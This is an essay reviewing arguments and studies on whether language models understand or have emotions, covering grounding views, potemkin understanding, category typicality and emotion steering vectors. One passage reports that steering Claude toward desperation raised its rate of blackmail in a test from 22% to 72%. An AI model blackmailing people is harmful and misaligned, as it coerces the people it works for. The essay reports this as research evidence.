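A language-only model has access to situations only through descriptions. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that this is not enough for understanding. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages from their statistical patterns. One day an islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot understand them because it has no experience of coconuts or catapults.

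Ramidi and Scharp answer that the octopus could work out what the words refer to if it had a camera. It could compute a map of its pictures, try many ways of fitting this map to the map of the islanders' words, and keep the one that fits best. When Schnaus and colleagues blindly matched a vision model to a language model, the best fit was sometimes entirely correct. This is a good reply to the claim that patterns in text contain no information about the world. But this octopus has a camera, so the reply shows only that language plus some perception could be enough.

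Ramidi and Scharp's other argument does not depend on the camera. Words occur together because people experience the things they describe together. "Grief" appears near "funeral" because people grieve at funerals, so a model's arrangement of words has a causal link to real funerals through the people who wrote about them. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that such a link is enough for a model's words to have meaning. They may be right about the words, but a printed thesaurus compiled from the same texts would have the same causal history, and nobody thinks that a thesaurus has concepts. A thesaurus does not use its structure, so the second premise is more important than it first appears.

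### Bodies and stakes

On some grounding views, even normal links to situations and words would not be enough for having the concept of an emotion. On one of these views, you need a body that can tense up and a heart that can pound to know what fear is. On another, you need a stake in events, because fear responds to a threat to something one cares about, and a system to which nothing matters could not fully understand what a threat is. Zare argues similarly that emotion itself requires something like a body to regulate, because without one good and bad cannot matter to a system. A further argument is needed to show that having the concept of an emotion requires this too.

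The usual reply is that people know a lot about emotions they have rarely or never felt. A teenager who has never been bereaved can predict that a widower may find the anniversary of his wife's death difficult, and that a joke at the funeral could comfort or hurt him. People born blind also share sighted people's intuitive theory of how colour works. These cases show that concepts can extend well beyond experience, but not that a system could have them without any experience, because the teenager has been sad before and blind people have other senses.

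The philosopher Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment about Mary helps to separate knowing facts about an experience from knowing what it is like. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Someone who had read everything about fear but never felt it would presumably learn something similar from their first fright. They would already know what frightens people, what frightened people do, and how fear differs from anxiety. If having the concept of fear means knowing facts like these, it seems possible without feeling. If it also requires knowing what fear is like, no similarity table could establish that a model has the concept, and the dispute becomes one about feeling.

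Grounding views also imply that a system without a body should have gaps in its knowledge. Xu and colleagues found such a gap for bodily sensations in GPT-3.5, but hardly any in GPT-4. A more specific test could check whether a model can distinguish visceral disgust from moral disapproval, a pair from Zare's list in which only disgust includes a bodily reaction of rejection. If a model could do this reliably in unfamiliar stories, then lacking a body would not have left a gap there. So far, the evidence better fits the idea that a body is a useful source of knowledge about emotion than the idea that such knowledge requires one.

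### Correct definitions, wrong examples

If a person arranges 30 emotions much as other people do, we can be fairly confident that they understand those emotions. Mancoridis and colleagues explain why this inference works for people and why it may fail for models.

Mancoridis and colleagues describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0), with f* as the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the usual human misunderstandings. They call such a set of questions a keystone. But a model may have misunderstandings that no person has, so it could answer every keystone question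 correctly even though its f differs from f*. They call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

To look for it, they asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. For the concepts a model had defined correctly, the researchers then set three kinds of task:

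| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | About 27% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something into or out of being an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The error rate on the first task is doubled so that guessing would score 1. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to write a rhyme that fit it, and then correctly judged that its own words did not rhyme.

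The researchers also tested whether the models were consistent with themselves. When a model produced an example and then judged it in a separate query, its judgment contradicted its first answer about 11% of the time. In a broader test, models wrote new questions on a topic, answered them and graded the answers, and about 31% of the grades did not fit the answers. The two tests seem to measure different things, because o3-mini hardly ever contradicted itself on the first but did so on about a third of the items in the second. Mancoridis and colleagues treat the second result as a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But some of these errors could be slips, since a model can make a mistake tracing a complicated family tree and still know what a second cousin is.

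A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students can also memorise definitions without being able to apply them, and that the study has no human baseline. The missing baseline is the most serious weakness, because without it we can't tell how much of the 27% or 40% comes from hard tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues answer with examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but selected examples can't replace a measured rate. The post still accepts that people would probably do better than the models. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better.

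The reasoning applies directly to emotion maps, although none of the 32 concepts is an emotion. A human-like map is a keystone for people but may not be one for models. Gemini's failure on the clip of the unanswered high-five could be an example of this, but a written test would be clearer. Researchers could ask a model to define awkwardness, write a scene that is awkward but not embarrassing, and later judge that scene without being told where it came from. They would need to give people the same tasks.

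*LECAT* (2026), a study of how language models learn categories, separates three abilities that such tests could cover: remembering facts about a category, applying them to new members, and adjusting them to the context. For emotion, the last would include recognising that tears at a wedding usually express joy. A model could have a very human-like map and still lack this ability, because the map gives each emotion the same position in every context.

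### What counts as using a structure

A model may apply a concept correctly without using the structure that researchers found. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes an experiment in which Gilg and colleagues found a direction in Gemma-3-27B's activations that tracks how much the model prefers a task. Steering the model along this direction made it choose tasks it would otherwise have rejected. But removing the direction hardly changed its ordinary choices, so Gemma can use this representation but seems to have other ways of choosing. In a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, steering had no effect.

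Zare proposes a broader standard, adapted from four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein suggested for deciding whether a language model has beliefs. In Zare's assessment, the use condition has the best support, because steering changes behaviour. Coherence has partial support, since similar emotions have similar representations, but nobody has tested systematically whether these representations stay similar when the text is reworded. Uniformity would require one method of reading the representation to work across different subjects, and Zare finds no evidence that it does. Accuracy has no direct equivalent, because an emotion is appropriate or inappropriate rather than true or false.

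That last point holds for emotions but not for judgments about them. A model that represents the ignored player as feeling admiration is wrong. All four conditions therefore apply to emotion concepts, which makes it easier to show that a model has a concept of fear than to show that it is afraid.

### Category boundaries and typical members

The first premise, that the model's arrangement is like ours, is well supported at a coarse level. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) tested whether the likeness holds within categories. It used classic human judgments from the 1970s about 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, including ratings of how typical each item is of its category.

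The researchers clustered the items by their embeddings in more than 40 models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and compared the clusters with the human categories. On a score where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groupings, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. Size helped surprisingly little. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, and word embeddings from a decade ago did about as well as many modern models. Models can apparently learn a rough version of the human categories easily from text.

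The embeddings generally separate birds from furniture but barely reflect that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. To test typicality, the researchers correlated people's ratings with how close each item's embedding was to that of its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird". For most models, the correlation was below 0.2. It was even lower in the layers that separated the categories best than in the input embeddings. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) starts from the same contrast between categories and typicality and repeats both tests with features from sparse autoencoders.

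Shani and colleagues explain the contrast as a difference in compression. They score a grouping of items X into clusters C with

L = I(X; C) + β · (average squared distance from the cluster's centre)

where I(X; C) is the number of bits of information that an item's cluster gives about which item it is, and β sets the weight of the second term. A lower score means a more efficient grouping. Take joy, calm, anger and sadness at their positions in the rectangle, with β = 1. If we group them by valence, knowing the cluster gives 1 bit, and each emotion is at a squared distance of 1 from its centre, so L = 2. If we group them by arousal, the first term is still 1 but the squared distance is 4, so L = 5.

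The models' clusters had lower scores than the human categories for every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" detail that helps them reason flexibly. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the algorithm that formed the models' clusters is designed to form groups with a small spread, which the second term rewards. If the researchers measured the spread of the human categories in the same embeddings, the models' clusters were almost certain to score lower. The claim about flexible reasoning also goes beyond the data. Efficiency had no clear relation to the models' scores on a standard test of knowledge. The correlation was −0.20, and the rank correlation was 0.51.

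The typicality result is more secure, but it concerns models' embeddings, not their answers. A model's answers may well rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin even if its embedding for "robin" is not especially close to "bird". When Kwon and colleagues asked models directly how similar emotion concepts are, the answers agreed closely with English speakers' ratings. Part of that agreement comes from valence, but the first premise may still be truer of models' answers than of their internal distances. Shani and colleagues also had to leave out the most capable commercial models because the test requires access to embeddings.

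The same contrast may exist for emotion. The largest Llama model usually chose a word from the right broad group of emotions but seldom the exact word. Researchers could test typicality directly by asking people to rate terror, panic, dread and nervousness as examples of fear, then checking whether their distances from fear inside a model follow the same order.

### Emotion concepts and functional emotions

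If the argument succeeded, it would establish only that models have concepts of emotion. Some of the evidence for it also led the Anthropic team to use a stronger term in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), where they wrote that Claude has "functional emotions". Williams notes that the team thinks the difference between representing emotion concepts and having emotions as people do may not matter for understanding what the model does.

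The psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross think it does matter. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, they argue that emotions have two main functions. Emotions help a person interpret a situation in light of its context and what the person cares about, and they reorganise how the person then thinks and acts. When someone is frightened, their attention narrows to the threat, they decide faster, they remember frightening things more readily, and their body prepares to flee. These changes last as long as the episode and then fade.

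Goldenberg and Gross find partial support for the first function in the Claude study, because the model's representations respond flexibly to the emotional meaning of a conversation. But Sofroniew and colleagues found one consistent vector per emotion, and people do not seem to have uniform neural signatures of this kind. Goldenberg and Gross cite a review of hundreds of brain-imaging studies in which no emotion category consistently and specifically activated its own region. Later work found that patterns of activity for the same emotion vary between people and between occasions. Goldenberg and Gross conclude that a consistent fear vector looks more like a learned representation of what "fear" means than like a state of fear.

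This argument has weaknesses. The vectors are consistent partly because researchers compute them by averaging over many stories. An average can be stable even if individual cases differ a lot, so a fair comparison would measure how much the activations vary from one frightening story to the next. The review also looked for brain regions, whereas a vector is a pattern across many units. Horikawa and colleagues found that emotion categories predict patterns of brain activity fairly well, even though the activity is spread over many regions.

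Goldenberg and Gross call the evidence on the second function mixed, but their discussion of it is almost entirely negative. They accept that steering Claude towards desperation and away from calm changed its output, raising its rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. But they argue that the processing behind the output did not change, because every pass through the network follows the same fixed steps, with no narrowing of attention and no faster decisions.

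Although the steps are fixed, how much each token draws on the earlier ones depends on the activations, so a fear vector could in principle narrow what the model takes into account. A model that writes out its reasoning can also take more or less time before it decides. Williams describes an experiment in which Han and colleagues found something like this. They trained a small model on a maze with rewards and penalties and extracted a vector for the penalised outcomes. When they added this vector during mathematics problems, the model's reasoning fell into loops of self-interruption and self-doubt. The vector changed how the model worked through a problem as well as its tone, but this is far from the coordinated changes that Goldenberg and Gross describe. They say they would accept sustained changes in attention, speed and response as evidence of emotion, and would not require a body.

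Williams makes a related point about valence: a state that is pleasant or unpleasant for a system should make it seek more or less of something, and should belong to the system rather than being attributed to someone else. The Claude study offers little evidence of either. Steering with either the happy or the sad vector reduced blackmail, so pleasantness alone does not explain that behaviour. The researchers also found no significant representations specific to Claude's own character. The model used the same vectors for the user's emotions and for those of people in stories.

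This last finding is what we would expect of an emotion concept, since people use one concept of fear for themselves, their friends and characters in novels. It is awkward, though, for the claim that the model has emotions of its own. On this question, critics of the "functional emotions" label agree with the argument's conclusion more than they might seem to. Goldenberg and Gross say that Claude has learned to represent emotional concepts.

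Even a full set of emotion-like functions would not settle whether a model feels anything. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess consciousness in AI, discusses the view that the emotion vectors are evidence of what models have learned to imitate, not of consciousness. That view is hard to rule out from the vectors alone, because models learn from huge amounts of text by people who have feelings.

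### The evidence each claim needs

People make weaker and stronger claims about models and emotion, and often treat evidence for a weaker claim as evidence for a stronger one.

| Claim about a model | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Its judgments of emotion are like people's | Agreement with people on new items, compared with a noise ceiling and with a baseline that knows only valence | High agreement on six emotion words or on ratings it may have memorised |
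| Its internal structure is like people's | Matching distances in its activations, with the layer and measure chosen in advance, including distances between similar emotions | An axis fitted to a few dozen emotions and tested on the same ones |
| It uses that structure | Changes to the distances between emotions that alter its judgments in the predicted way, and worse judgments when the structure is removed | A steering vector that changes the tone of its text |
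| It grasps the concept of an emotion | Consistent success at defining, recognising, producing and explaining cases, in unfamiliar contexts and with people doing the same tasks | A correct definition or a human-like similarity map |
| It feels the emotion | Lasting changes in its processing and motivation that concern its own situation, plus a well-supported theory of which such states are conscious | Any of the evidence above, or its own statement that it feels something |
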